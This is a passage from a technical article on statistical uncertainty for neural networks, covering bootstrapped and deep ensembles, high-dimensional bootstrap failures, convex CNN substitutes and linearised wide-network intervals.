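A second network can be trained from the same starting weights, but with every training target set to zero. Its prediction at x is s(x) − A(x)s(X), and subtracting this from the first network's prediction leaves A(x)y, which doesn't depend on the starting weights. Doing this for the original data and one resample takes four training runs, and Lam's cheap bootstrap can turn the results into an interval. In tests on 16 settings, with 100 simulated datasets each, the 95% intervals covered the true value 97% to 100% of the time.

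In these tests, each hidden layer had 32 neurons per training example, or 32,768 neurons for 1,024 examples. Ordinary networks are much narrower, and their weights usually move too far for the theory to apply. The method also gives intervals only for predictions.

### Is local uncertainty worth having?

A deep ensemble finds several minima but has only one network at each, so adding the uncertainty around each minimum should improve its predictions. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on two image datasets, a text dataset and a molecular dataset. They trained each kind of network 30 times and formed ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 networks. They added local uncertainty in three ways. The first, SWAG, fits a normal distribution to the weights that a network visits during further training. The second uses a normal distribution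 over the last layer's weights, with the inverse Hessian as its covariance, and the third refines that distribution into a more flexible one.

Adding local uncertainty nearly always helped single networks, but among ensembles of ten or more, the plain ones usually predicted better on data like the training data. Jordahn and colleagues ranked five methods by the probability each assigned to the correct answers, with 1 as the best rank. For single networks, SWAG had an average rank of 1.4, compared with 4.6 for ordinary networks. In ensembles of 20, SWAG averaged 3.1 and the plain ensemble 2.2. The main exception was the molecular dataset, where some ensembles with local uncertainty did slightly better.

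Jordahn and colleagues tested whether the local distributions were too wide by multiplying the covariance matrices by factors between 0.001 and 1. On the two image datasets, shrinking the matrices improved the predictions in every case but one. With SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width did better than both the plain ensemble and the full local distribution, especially for ensembles of five and ten. Some local uncertainty can therefore help a medium-sized ensemble, but the standard methods seem to add too much. Local uncertainty also helped the ensembles recognise unfamiliar kinds of data, though in large ensembles it made predictions on familiar data worse.

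Jordahn and colleagues point out that their approximations are crude and that they tuned each network's local distribution separately, which can make the combined ensemble underconfident. They also estimated Bayesian uncertainty instead of sampling variance, so the study doesn't directly test Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles or Twin-Boot. Still, it is good evidence that someone who only wants better predictions on familiar data should use extra compute to train more networks.

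A confidence interval for the true function must also account for the data variance, which adding networks trained on the same data never reduces. Based on the Boston estimates from Sluijterman and colleagues, the data account for 75% of the variance of a five-network average and 92% for a twenty-network average.

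## Would a single minimum be enough?

The methods described so far are meant to keep every replica near the same minimum. But even if the loss had only one minimum, the bootstrap could give the wrong variance. The theorems behind the bootstrap also assume that there are many data points per parameter, that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and that the residuals still reflect the noise in the data. Large networks often meet none of these conditions. Convex problems isolate the effect of each failure, since no replica can end in a separate basin.

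### Many parameters per data point

In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom (2016) tested the bootstrap on linear regression. They simulated 1,000 datasets of 500 observations, with normally distributed inputs and noise, and fitted models with 5 to 250 parameters. For each dataset they drew 1,000 resamples and computed a 95% percentile interval for one coefficient, chosen in advance. This is about as easy as regression gets, since the model is correct and the minimum is unique. An accurate interval should miss the true coefficient 5% of the time.

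| Parameters | Misses, resampling residuals | Misses, resampling pairs | Pairs variance ÷ correct variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.08 |
| 50 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 1.04 |
| 150 | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.33 |
| 250 | 18.8% | 0.0% | 2.81 |

Both methods work with 5 parameters, but as the number grows, resampling residuals makes the intervals too narrow and resampling pairs makes them too wide. With 250 parameters, the intervals from residuals miss the true value nearly four times too often. The intervals from pairs never miss it, because they are on average 74% wider than the standard ones. When El Karoui and Purdom also multiplied each row of inputs by its own random factor, the intervals from pairs became up to 3.6 times too wide.

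The intervals from resampled residuals are too narrow because, as described earlier, the residuals have only about (n − p)/n of the noise variance when a model has p parameters and n observations. For 250 parameters, this makes the standard error √0.5 ≈ 0.71 times the correct value, so a normal interval should miss the true value 17% of the time. The same calculation gives 10% for 150 parameters and 6% for 50, so the variance shortfall explains nearly all of the error. For squared error, the correction is to divide each residual by √(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is the observation's leverage. A similar correction did not help with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors. For that loss, El Karoui and Purdom had more success with rescaled leave-one-out prediction errors, which reduced the miss rate at 250 parameters from 17.4% to 3.4%.

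Resampling pairs fails because a resample has too few distinct observations. Out of 500, about 316 appear at least once. With 250 parameters, that leaves 66 observations more than the fit needs, compared with 250 in the full data, so each replica is much less stable than the original fit. For squared error and normal inputs, El Karoui and Purdom derived how much this inflates the variance on average. Writing κ for p/n and v for a resampling weight with mean 1, the ratio to the correct variance approaches

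(1 − κ)/(1 − κ − E[(1 + cv)⁻²]) − 1/κ

where c solves E[1/(1 + cv)] = 1 − κ. The proof requires weights bounded above zero. But with Poisson counts, which closely approximate ordinary resampling, the formula gives 1.3 for 150 parameters and 2.9 for 250, close to the simulated values.

The formula also suggests correcting the bootstrap by making the weights slightly less variable. El Karoui and Purdom used 1 − a + a × Poisson(1) and chose a to give the right variance. With a = 0.92 for 250 parameters, the intervals missed 5.7% of the time. But using a = 0.95 would make the variance about 30% too high, and the right value depends on the distribution of the inputs. The correction is therefore of little use to someone who chose the bootstrap to avoid assumptions about that distribution.

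The sandwich formula is no more reliable, because it uses the same shrunken residuals. With 250 parameters, it gives about half the correct variance, while the refits it is supposed to approximate give 2.8 times the correct variance. The leave-one-out jackknife overcorrects and gives about twice the correct variance. With few parameters, all of these methods would agree.

### Adding a penalty

Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*, extended the analysis to models with a penalty on the squared parameters, which makes the minimum unique even when parameters outnumber data points. They derived exact limits for ridge regression (least squares with this penalty) and for logistic regression, as the numbers of data points and parameters grow in a fixed ratio. Simulations of ridge regression with 200 parameters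 matched the theory closely.

With a very small penalty and more data points than parameters, the errors were in the same directions as before. With more parameters than data points, both kinds of resampling underestimated the variance. The penalty that gives the best predictions reduced the problem greatly, especially for residual resampling, but did not remove it.

In ridge regression, however, resampling pairs estimates the variance more accurately than the jackknife or residual resampling when data are plentiful. With m data points per parameter, the true variance shrinks as 1/m, and the error in the pairs estimate shrinks as 1/m³, compared with 1/m² for the other two methods. But resampling pairs misses nearly all of the bias that the penalty introduces. The true squared bias shrinks as 1/m², while the bootstrap's estimate of it shrinks as 1/m⁴, so the intervals can be centred in the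 wrong place even when their width is right.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has about 220 weights per image, far more than the 0.5 parameters per observation at which the simple regression broke down. But the number of weights is a crude measure of how much a network can adapt to its data, because many combinations of weights have little or no effect on its output.

### Flat directions

Suppose a model predicts w₁ + w₂ for every case, and the data are again 2, 4, 4, 6 and 9. The squared-error loss is convex, but every pair of weights that adds up to 5 is a minimum. The loss has curvature 4 in the direction (1, 1) and zero in the direction (1, −1), so its Hessian has no inverse and the sandwich formula does not apply.

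Gradient descent changes the two weights by the same amount, so their difference never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (2.5, 2.5), and one that starts at (3, 1) ends at (3.5, 1.5). If every replica has the same start, the bootstrap variance of w₁ is a quarter of the variance of the average, or 1.12/4 = 0.28. If the starting weights are independent with variance 1, they add another 0.5. More data would shrink only the 0.28. The minima here form a single connected set with no barriers, yet the seed still adds variance unrelated to the data.

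A penalty makes the minimum unique. A tiny penalty on w₁² + w₂² gives (2.5, 2.5) from any start, and the variance of w₁ is again 0.28. A tiny penalty on w₁² + 4w₂² gives (4, 1), and the variance is 0.72. Each figure is the correct bootstrap variance for its own penalised fit, but neither measures how tightly the data constrain w₁, since any value of w₁ fits equally well with a suitable w₂.

#### Units the network doesn't need

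In networks, the true function can also create flat directions. Fukumizu (1999) points out in *Generalization Error of Linear Neural Networks in Unidentifiable Cases* that the true parameters are not identifiable if a smaller network could produce the same function. Medeiros and Teräsvirta try to avoid this problem of unneeded units by starting with a small network.

A simplified case shows why the usual normal limit fails. Suppose the target outputs are pure noise with variance σ², so the network needs no hidden units, but it has one. Suppose this unit's input weights have only two possible settings, which produce uncorrelated outputs with a mean square of 1. For either setting, the best output weight v̂ is approximately normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/n. It lowers the average training loss by v̂², so training picks the setting with the larger |v̂|.

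The fitted output weight is therefore the larger, in absolute value, of two independent normal variables. It is rarely close to its true value of zero, because both variables would have to be close to zero. Its variance is (1 + 2/π)σ²/n, 64% more than for a unit with a fixed setting. The fit is equally likely to choose either setting, no matter how much data there is.

The bootstrap does not reproduce this coin toss. If the first setting's output weight happens to be 2.5 standard errors from zero and the second's is almost exactly zero, about 93% of replicas land on the first setting. If the two weights are equal, the replicas split evenly. At any sample size, nearly all replicas can therefore land on the same setting, even though a new dataset would reverse that result half the time.

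*On the Asymptotic Distribution of the Least-Squares Estimators in Unidentifiable Models* (Hayasaka, Kitahara and Usui, 2004) shows more generally that estimates of redundant parameters are never asymptotically normal.

The training loss also behaves unusually when a network has redundant units. In a regular model, the log-likelihood of the best fit exceeds that of the true parameters by an amount that stays bounded in probability as the data grow. Fukumizu, in *Likelihood ratio of unidentifiable models and multilayer neural networks*, proves a lower bound on this gap proportional to log n, where n is the number of data points, for networks with at least two redundant hidden units. The logarithm could arise because two S-shaped units can form a narrow bump, which training can place wherever the noise is largest. More data gives training more places to choose from, and the largest of K independent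 squared standard normal variables grows like 2 log K. So training uses unneeded units to fit noise, in addition to the flat directions they add.

### When the network fits every training point

A perfect fit causes trouble for resampled pairs as well as residuals. If each example's loss is zero at the fitted weights ŵ, the reweighted loss L*(ŵ) is also zero for any resampling weights, so ŵ is a minimum of every replica's loss. If all the resampling weights are positive, as in the Bayesian bootstrap, the replicas have exactly the same set of perfect fits as the original data. Ordinary resampling leaves some examples out, which can only make the set larger.

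A replica that starts from the original fit never moves, because every example's gradient is zero there. A method that trains one network to a perfect fit and then continues training on resampled pairs will therefore estimate the sampling variance as zero.

Starting each replica from scratch does not fix this. Suppose a linear model has three weights and two training cases. The first case involves only w₁ and has an output of 2, and the second involves only w₂ and has an output of 3. Training from zero gives (2, 3, 0) for any positive bootstrap weights on the two cases, so the Bayesian bootstrap gives a variance of zero for all three model weights. But if the outputs have noise variance σ² and the inputs are fixed, w₁ and w₂ each have a sampling variance of σ².

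The ordinary bootstrap gives w₂ some spread. A quarter of the resamples omit the second case, and in those w₂ stays at 0. In the rest it reaches 3, so its variance is 9 × ¾ × ¼ ≈ 1.7. But this variance comes from the distance between the output and the starting weight, and would be the same if the data had no noise.

In a larger problem of the same kind, a resample omits each case about 37% of the time. If a weight has true value w and starts at zero, the average bootstrap variance is about 0.23(w² + σ²), when it should be σ². It is too small if w² is less than about 3.3σ² and too large otherwise. The bootstrap measures the effect of training the model without a given example, which is reasonable to want to know but is not the sampling variance.

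In real networks, different resampling weights change the route training takes, so replicas can end at different perfect fits even when they share a starting point and a set of minima. The distance between them depends on the optimiser as well as the data.

If a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss can separate the classes perfectly, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. Without a penalty or early stopping, there is then no minimum whose sampling variance the bootstrap could estimate.

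### A convex version of a convolutional network

Some researchers have avoided these difficulties by changing the model. Du, Barut and Jin (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification in CNN Through the Bootstrap of Convex Neural Networks*, bootstrap a convex substitute for a small convolutional network, which is an image network that applies the same filters to every patch of an image. Zhang, Liang and Wainwright introduced this substitute in 2017. In its simplest form it computes

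f(x) = Σₚ Aₚᵀzₚ(x)

where zₚ(x) contains the pixels of patch p. The vector Aₚ replaces the products of the filters and the output weights, so the function is linear in its parameters. Because the patches share a few filters, the matrix A with columns Aₚ should have low rank. Limiting the rank directly would make the problem non-convex, so the method instead limits the sum of A's singular values, which is a convex constraint.

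Du and colleagues bootstrap the model as follows:

1. Train it on the original data.
2. Draw a resample and refit the model, starting from the parameters of the previous replica.
3. Compute the class probabilities for each test image.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and take percentiles of the probabilities as the interval.

Starting each refit from the previous replica's parameters reduces the number of training steps about tenfold. In a non-convex network, this would tend to keep each replica near the last one's minimum, but in a convex model the starting point doesn't matter as long as the refit reaches the optimum. If each refit closes only half of the remaining gap in some direction, the variance of the replicas in that direction settles at a third of the correct value. In one demonstration, Du and colleagues used only five training iterations per replica, which may well be too few.

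#### What the theorems cover

Du and colleagues prove two theorems for a version with a smoothed penalty. The first shows that the bootstrap distribution of the score f(x) matches its sampling distribution in large samples. That sampling distribution is centred on the best penalised model, which may differ from the truth. The second shows that the bootstrap is consistent if a two-layer network with linear activations and finitely many filters could classify the data perfectly.

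With linear activations, however, the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the theorems effectively cover a penalised logistic regression. Even this convex model can have flat directions in its loss. If patches overlap, the same pixel has a weight in each of them, and the score depends only on their total, as with w₁ + w₂. The penalty then determines how the total is divided, so the theorems are more useful for scores than for individual parameters.

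To handle nonlinear activations, the method replaces the pixels with features computed from comparisons between patches. The theorems still apply if the features do not depend on the training examples and their number grows more slowly than the dataset. The standard version of the method meets neither condition. Du and colleagues suggest computing the features from a separate set of images, which do not need labels, and using fewer comparisons.

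#### Borrowing features from a deep network

To handle deeper networks, Du and colleagues pass each image through an existing network and use the output of its last convolutional layer as the input to the convex model. For photographs of cats and dogs, they used VGG16, which other researchers had trained on ImageNet. The theory still applies as long as the existing network was trained without any of the new training data. But the bootstrap refits only the convex model, so the intervals leave out all uncertainty about the deep network's weights.

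If no suitable network is available, they propose "Train and Forget", which trains an ordinary network on the dataset of interest, then on an unrelated dataset until its accuracy on the first falls to chance. For a dataset of clothing images, they trained for 30 epochs on the clothes and then 30 on handwritten digits. They argue that this removes the features' dependence on the original training data, but acknowledge that the method lacks the theoretical validity of the basic approach.

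The argument is not convincing, because accuracy can fall to chance when the final layers change, even if the convolutional layers still contain information from the original data. In the clothing experiment, the forgotten network's features gave much better predictions than features from a network trained only on digits (log-likelihood −261 versus −355). The earlier training on clothes is a likely reason, and if so, the features still depend on the data that the bootstrap treats as new.

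#### Short intervals are not enough

Du and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble of 20 networks and with a bootstrap of an ordinary network. Each table cell gives the log-likelihood of the test labels (higher is better), followed by the average length of a 95% interval for a class probability.

| Images | Convex network, bootstrapped | Ensemble | Ordinary network, bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
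| Digits | −3.1, 0.0010 | −5.2, 0.0045 | −6.9, 0.0021 |
| Blurred digits | −8.8, 0.0074 | −10.3, 0.0300 | −7.8, 0.0060 |
| Cats and dogs | −223, 0.065 | −240, 0.129 | −335, 0.072 |
| Clothes | −355, 0.072 | −363, 0.116 | −458, 0.105 |

The convex network had both the best predictions and the shortest intervals on three of the four datasets. Better prediction is useful, but Du and colleagues also count shorter intervals as better, and they did not measure coverage. A method that always reported zero-length intervals would be best by that standard. They would need simulated data with known class probabilities to check whether the intervals are the right length.

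### A network wide enough to be linear

Huang and colleagues keep the network but assume that it is extremely wide. Training then barely changes the gradient of its output with respect to its weights, so the network behaves like a linear model around its starting weights w₀:

f(x; w) ≈ s(x) + J(x)(w − w₀)

Here s(x) is the output of the untrained network and J(x) is the gradient at the start. They train with squared error plus a penalty λ‖w − w₀‖², which pulls the weights towards their starting values. For each start, this problem is convex and has a unique minimum. Solving it gives the row vector A(x) that appeared earlier in the formula for the trained network's prediction:

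A(x) = K(x, X)(K(X, X) + λnI)⁻¹

The kernel K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ measures how similarly the network's outputs at x and x′ respond to changes in the weights. As the network gets wider, K approaches a fixed function that is the same for every seed. The seed then affects the prediction only through s, so subtracting the second network, which was trained on zeros, removes the seed's effect.

The model that predicts w₁ + w₂ shows how the subtraction works. Starting from (3, 1), training on the data gives (3.5, 1.5), and training on zeros gives (1, −1). The difference is (2.5, 2.5), which is also the result of training on the data from (0, 0).

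In that model the subtraction removes the seed's effect on both the weights and the prediction, but in a wide network it removes only the effect on the prediction. The difference between the two networks' weights is J(X)ᵀ(K(X, X) + λnI)⁻¹y, where y contains the training outputs. K no longer depends on the seed, but J does, because different initial weights give each neuron a different role. The method therefore can't provide a standard error for an individual weight, even in this idealised limit.

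#### How the theory copes with so many parameters

The guarantee holds even though the network has far more weights than data points. This doesn't contradict the results for linear regression, because the penalty limits the network's effective number of parameters. For this kind of model, that number is the trace of K(X, X)(K(X, X) + λnI)⁻¹. Huang and colleagues assume that λ approaches a positive constant as the dataset grows, which limits the trace enough that there are eventually many data points for each effective parameter.

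The drawback of a positive λ is bias, because the intervals cover a smoothed version of the true function, not the function itself. Huang and colleagues recommend a very small λ to make the difference negligible. But a smaller λ raises the effective number of parameters, so the large-sample theory becomes accurate only with more data.

#### Splitting the data instead of resampling

Huang and colleagues propose a method for large datasets that is simpler than their version using Lam's cheap bootstrap. They split the data into at least two batches, train a corrected pair of networks on each, and compute a t-interval from the batches' predictions. With four batches this takes eight training runs, but each uses only a quarter of the data. Splitting the data also avoids the repeated observations that cause problems in a resample. However, each network learns from a smaller dataset, which can make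 the results less stable when data are scarce.

In their main tests, the true function was the sum of the sines of 2 to 16 inputs, each between 0 and 0.2, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001. At a single test point, the 95% intervals from batching covered the true value in 95% to 99% of simulations. They were usually narrower than those from the cheap bootstrap. With 16 inputs and 1,024 examples, the average width was 0.039 for batching and 0.055 for the cheap bootstrap.

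The coverage is good, but the test is easy because a sine is almost a straight line between 0 and 0.2. The intervals are also wide for such a simple problem. With two inputs and 1,024 examples, an ordinary linear regression would typically come within about 0.0004 of the true value, 0.1997, while the average cheap-bootstrap interval extended about 0.01 either side of its centre. These tests also appear to have used more than the minimum of four training runs, because the ratio of the 95% widths to the 90% widths matches a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which implies four resamples and therefore ten runs.

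The correction also improved predictions. With eight inputs and 1,024 examples, the mean squared error was 8.5 × 10⁻⁴ for one network, 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ for an average of two, 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ for an average of five, and 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ for a corrected pair. In theory, the pair should match an ensemble of infinitely many networks. If one part of the error is unaffected by averaging and the rest is inversely proportional to the number of networks, the figures for one and five networks imply an error of about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for an infinite ensemble. The corrected pair's error is reasonably close to that, given how much the results varied between repetitions.

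#### Does the network in use behave this way?

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the finite width of a real network introduces an error that is very hard to quantify in practice. They say one could view their work as uncertainty quantification for linearised networks. If J changes during training, subtracting the second network may not cancel the effect of the seed.

An analyst can partly check whether the approximation holds by training a second pair on the same data with a different seed, which takes only two more training runs. If it holds, the corrected predictions from the two pairs should be the same, so any difference would reveal remaining seed variation. Clear disagreement would mean that the guarantee does not apply to that network, but agreement would not show that the intervals have the right width.

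## Do the replicas say more about predictions than about parameters?

Symmetry, one of the main problems with comparing weights, does not affect predictions. In the model that predicts |w|, random starting signs gave w a standard deviation of about 1, but the prediction had a standard deviation of only 0.05. Comparing the replicas' outputs therefore doesn't require matching neurons or knowing which symmetries the network has.

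Flat directions matter less too. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, work this out for a linear model with N weights and fewer than N training examples. Each starting weight has variance 1/N. Gradient descent moves the weights only in directions that the training inputs span, so in every other direction the weights keep their starting values. For an input x, the starting weights add

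‖P⊥x‖²/N

to the variance of the prediction, where P⊥x is the component of x perpendicular to all the training inputs. With a million weights and 1,000 examples, the starting values contribute about 0.999 to the sum of the weights' variances. But they contribute at most a millionth to the variance of a prediction, if x has length 1.

The function itself still varies, sometimes by a lot. Suppose that half of all training runs end in basins where the network predicts 1 at some input, and half in basins where it predicts 1.2. The seed then gives that prediction a variance of 0.01, and more data will not reduce it unless the basins' predictions converge. A bootstrap with a new seed for each replica estimates the combined variance from data and seed. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about which source is larger, and so about whether resampling is worthwhile.

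### Three early experiments

In 1992, Paass bootstrapped a small network on a noisy version of the XOR problem, which no linear model can solve. The network had eight on-off inputs. The correct output was 0.1 if most inputs were on in exactly one half, either the first four or the last four, and 0.9 otherwise, but one case in ten took the opposite value. Paass drew 100 training cases and trained 30 replicas, each on its own resample and from its own random starting weights, then checked for all 256 possible inputs whether the central range of the replicas' predictions contained the true expected output.

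| Hidden units | 50% intervals containing the truth | 80% intervals containing the truth | Typical width of the 50% interval, training inputs | Typical width, other inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 77% | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 44% | 70% | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The intervals were a little too narrow, but they widened where the network had seen no data, as they should. Coverage was best with two hidden units, which are enough for this problem. The percentages measure coverage across inputs for a single training set rather than across repeated experiments, so another training set could have given noticeably different figures. Paass also warned that reliable intervals would need about ten times as many replicas.

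The median of the replicas predicted better than one network trained on all the data. With two hidden units, its typical error on inputs outside the training set was 0.30, compared with 0.34 for the single network. Paass thought the varied starting weights might explain part of this improvement.

LeBaron and Weigend compared the variation due to the data split with the variation due to the network in *Evaluating Neural Network Predictors by Bootstrapping* (1994). They forecast daily trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange from 12 inputs, such as recent volumes and returns, using about 6,200 days of data. For each of 2,523 runs, they drew new training, validation and test sets and trained a new network with random starting weights, 2 to 6 hidden units and a random learning rate. They also trained 697 random networks on one fixed split. The forecast scores varied much more across the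 splits than across the networks.

Most of the variation in scores across splits probably came from the test sets. LeBaron and Weigend also fitted a linear model to every split, and its scores had a correlation of 0.936 with the networks'. A linear model with 13 coefficients hardly changes when it is refitted to a different selection of nearly 4,900 days, but its score depends on which 1,500 days are in the test set. Both models explained about half the variance in volume (an R² of about 0.5). If the data were normally distributed, an R² near 0.5 would vary across random test sets of that size with a standard deviation of about 0.018. The experiment therefore shows that a single split is a poor basis for comparing forecasting methods, which was LeBaron and Weigend's main concern, but it doesn't show that resampling the training data changes a network's predictions more than a new seed does.

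LeBaron and Weigend also used the replicas to forecast trading volume in the weeks before the stock market crash of October 1987, a period they had kept out of all the training and test sets. On many days the forecasts agreed closely but were all too high or all too low. They began to spread apart as the crash approached. LeBaron and Weigend cautioned that the spread was not a true confidence region for the volume.

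In *A Comparison of Some Error Estimates for Neural Network Models*, Tibshirani (1996) compared the bootstrap with the delta method and the sandwich formula as ways to estimate the standard error of a prediction. The bootstrap did best, partly because it captured the variation from the starting weights. The other two methods start from a single trained network, so they cannot capture that variation. Resampling therefore explains only part of the bootstrap's success.

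### Deep ensembles drop the resampling

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed deep ensembles, in which the networks all train on the full dataset and differ only in their random seed. The method is simple and became a standard way to estimate uncertainty.

In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) found that bootstrapped ensembles did no better than simpler ones, even after adjusting for the number of distinct training examples. The adjustment matters because each replica misses about 37% of those examples, which could have explained why resampling doesn't help. The result led them to question whether randomising the data is a useful source of uncertainty in deep learning at all.

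Besides changing the number of distinct examples, resampling makes averages less precise, because its random weights vᵢ make a few training examples count heavily while others hardly count. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ², which is about n/2 for weights with mean 1 and variance 1. This holds for both ordinary resampling and the Bayesian bootstrap, even though the Bayesian version keeps every example. Jain and Bates used the Bayesian weights, and their replicas still predicted less well than networks trained on the original data. Average accuracy was 80% instead of 83% on CIFAR-10, and 51% instead of 55% on ImageNet.

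A bootstrapped ensemble must make up for this loss with more variety among its members. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* examined nearly 600 classification ensembles and many ways of making their members more varied but individually worse. These methods could improve ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of the large networks that practitioners mostly use.

Better predictions and correct error bars are different goals, though. An analyst who wants to know how much a prediction would change with new data needs replicas that respond to changes in the data, even if each replica is slightly less accurate. Nixon and colleagues' finding is a good reason not to resample when the only aim is a more accurate ensemble, but it doesn't establish that the data contribute little to the variance.

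### The case for resampling when noise varies

In reply to Nixon and colleagues, Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that the earlier study used small ensembles and problems with little noise, and that it scored each prediction separately. They also objected that deep ensembles fail a simple check in linear regression. Members trained on the same dataset all find the same unique minimum, so the ensemble has no spread, however few observations there are.

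Scoring predictions separately can hide important differences between ensembles. Suppose we have ten photographs of one unfamiliar bird. In one ensemble, half the networks are certain that all ten show species A, and the other half are certain that all ten show species B. In another, every network gives each photograph a 50% chance of being species A. Both ensembles assign 50% to A for any single photograph, but the first assigns a probability of 1/2 to all ten being A, while the second assigns 1/1,024. Only under the first ensemble would learning one photograph's label settle the other nine. Dwaracherla and colleagues call predictions about several inputs together joint predictions, and argue that they matter for decisions an agent makes while it is still learning.

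They compared three kinds of ensemble:

- One used different starting weights only.
- One also had prior functions. Each member's output was the sum of a trained network and a fixed random network. Training cancels the random part near the data, but elsewhere the members continue to disagree.
- One had prior functions and bootstrapping as well.

#### The linear case

For linear regression they worked out what each ensemble can achieve. Their bootstrap adds random noise to the outputs in this case, instead of resampling examples. If the noise has the correct variance at every input, and the prior functions have the correct scale, a large ensemble exactly reproduces the Bayesian posterior distribution of the coefficients. Prior functions alone generally cannot. If γᵢ is the expected signal-to-noise ratio in direction i, γ̄ is the average of these ratios and T is the number of observations,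 then the expected divergence from the posterior is at least

½ Σᵢ ln[(1 + Tγ̄)/(1 + Tγᵢ)]

This holds for any such ensemble whose average is correct. The bound is zero if the γᵢ are all equal. With two directions whose ratios are 1 and 100, it is about 1.6 for 100 or more observations. Prior functions give the ensemble's uncertainty the wrong shape, so rescaling it does not help.

#### Networks

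The network experiments mostly followed the same pattern. On artificial classification problems with 100 inputs, all the ensembles and even a single network scored similarly on separate predictions, but prior functions clearly improved the joint predictions. Bootstrapping brought no further improvement when the researchers tuned the settings for each problem, but it helped when they used the same settings for every problem. When they changed a quarter of the training labels in one class, so that the noise depended on the input, bootstrapping improved the joint predictions even with tuning.

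On CIFAR-10, they kept each training image with probability p and gave the kept images a weight of 1/p. With the original labels, this didn't help, and p = 0.5 made the predictions worse. They then took a quarter of the images in five of the classes and relabelled them at random as one of the other five. With these labels, p = 0.75 and p = 0.9 improved the joint predictions, and p = 0.9 also improved the separate ones.

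Some resampling can therefore help when the noise is uneven. But the successful versions on CIFAR-10 were not bootstraps in the usual sense. Their resampling weights have variance (1 − p)/p, which is 1 for p = 0.5, 0.33 for p = 0.75 and 0.11 for p = 0.9. The derivation of the sandwich formula shows that the variance of the replicas is proportional to the variance of these weights. The ensemble that predicted best, with p = 0.9, should therefore show only about a ninth of the sampling variance, so the data's contribution to its standard errors would be about a third of the right size.

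### Measuring the data and the seed separately

Jain and Bates made the most direct comparison of the two sources in modern networks. For a classifier, they measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between the label of a new case and the model's parameters. It is the amount by which knowing the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label. Write H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ for the entropy of a set of class probabilities, which is largest when all the classes are equally likely. With B bootstrap replicas, whose predictions are p₁ to p_B, the estimate is

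H(p̄) − (1/B) Σ_b H(p_b)

where p̄ is the average prediction. If one replica gives a class a probability of 90% and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, with an entropy of 0.69 for two classes. Each replica's own entropy is 0.33, so the estimate is 0.37. If both replicas predict 50%, the estimate is zero, because the uncertainty is then all about the outcome and not about the model.

When the replicas differ only slightly, the estimate is close to the sum over classes of each class probability's variance divided by twice its average. For two classes, this sum is Var(p)/(2p(1 − p)). A standard deviation of 0.02 gives 0.0008 if the average probability is 50%, and 0.0042 if it is 95%. The same disagreement gives a larger estimate when the outcome is more predictable, because more data could then help more.

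The estimate splits exactly into a resampling part and a seed part. For each resample, Jain and Bates average the predictions over seeds. The resampling part is the entropy of the overall average minus the mean entropy of these per-resample averages. It measures how much the averages differ between resamples. The seed part measures how much networks trained on the same resample differ. The formula for an ordinary deep ensemble is the same as for the seed part, but with the original data in place of a resample.

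They measured both parts for every test case in four tasks, then fitted a straight line through the origin to find the typical ratio between them. The ratios in the table's middle columns are the resampling part divided by the seed part.

| Task | Training examples | Training method | Bayesian weights | Ordinary resampling | Deep ensemble ÷ seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 50,000 | From scratch | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
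| ImageNet images | 1.28 million | From scratch | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.92 |
| AG News articles | 120,000 | Fine-tuning a small language model | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Skin lesion images | 900 | New layers on fixed features | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The seed part was larger in every task. A deep ensemble gave values close to the seed part and ranked the test cases in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture the larger source of uncertainty.

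The true ratios may be even lower, because an average over a finite number of seeds still contains some seed variation, which is included in the estimated resampling effect. With B seeds per resample, this adds about 1/B to the ratio when differences are small. Correcting for it reduces the CIFAR-10 ratio from 0.11 to about 0.07 (25 seeds) and the ImageNet ratio from 0.30 to about 0.20 (10 seeds).

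Jain and Bates suggest that practitioners who want to reduce uncertainty may do better to train a larger ensemble than to collect more data. This is reasonable advice for the first few networks. But averaging M networks divides only the seed variance by roughly M. With a ratio of 0.11, the data become the larger source of variance once the ensemble has more than nine networks. With the corrected ratio of 0.07, this happens at about 14 networks, and for the skin images it happens at two. More data can also reduce the variation between seeds, as Jiménez and colleagues found on their artificial problem.

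### The theorem and the networks

Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the Bayesian mutual information to the bootstrap estimate approaches 1 as the amount of data grows. In a logistic regression with two parameters, 100 replicas agreed very well with a standard Bayesian computation. The theorem rests on twelve assumptions, many of them the usual conditions for bootstrapping M-estimators. It also requires that the model is correct and that training brings the slope of the loss almost exactly to zero. The predictions must not have tails so extreme that they dominate the variance, and the Bayesian prior must have positive density around the true parameters.

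Interchangeable neurons violate the usual condition that the solution is unique, and surplus neurons also make the Hessian singular. Jain and Bates acknowledge that assuming a correct model and identifiable parameters is doubtful for deep networks.

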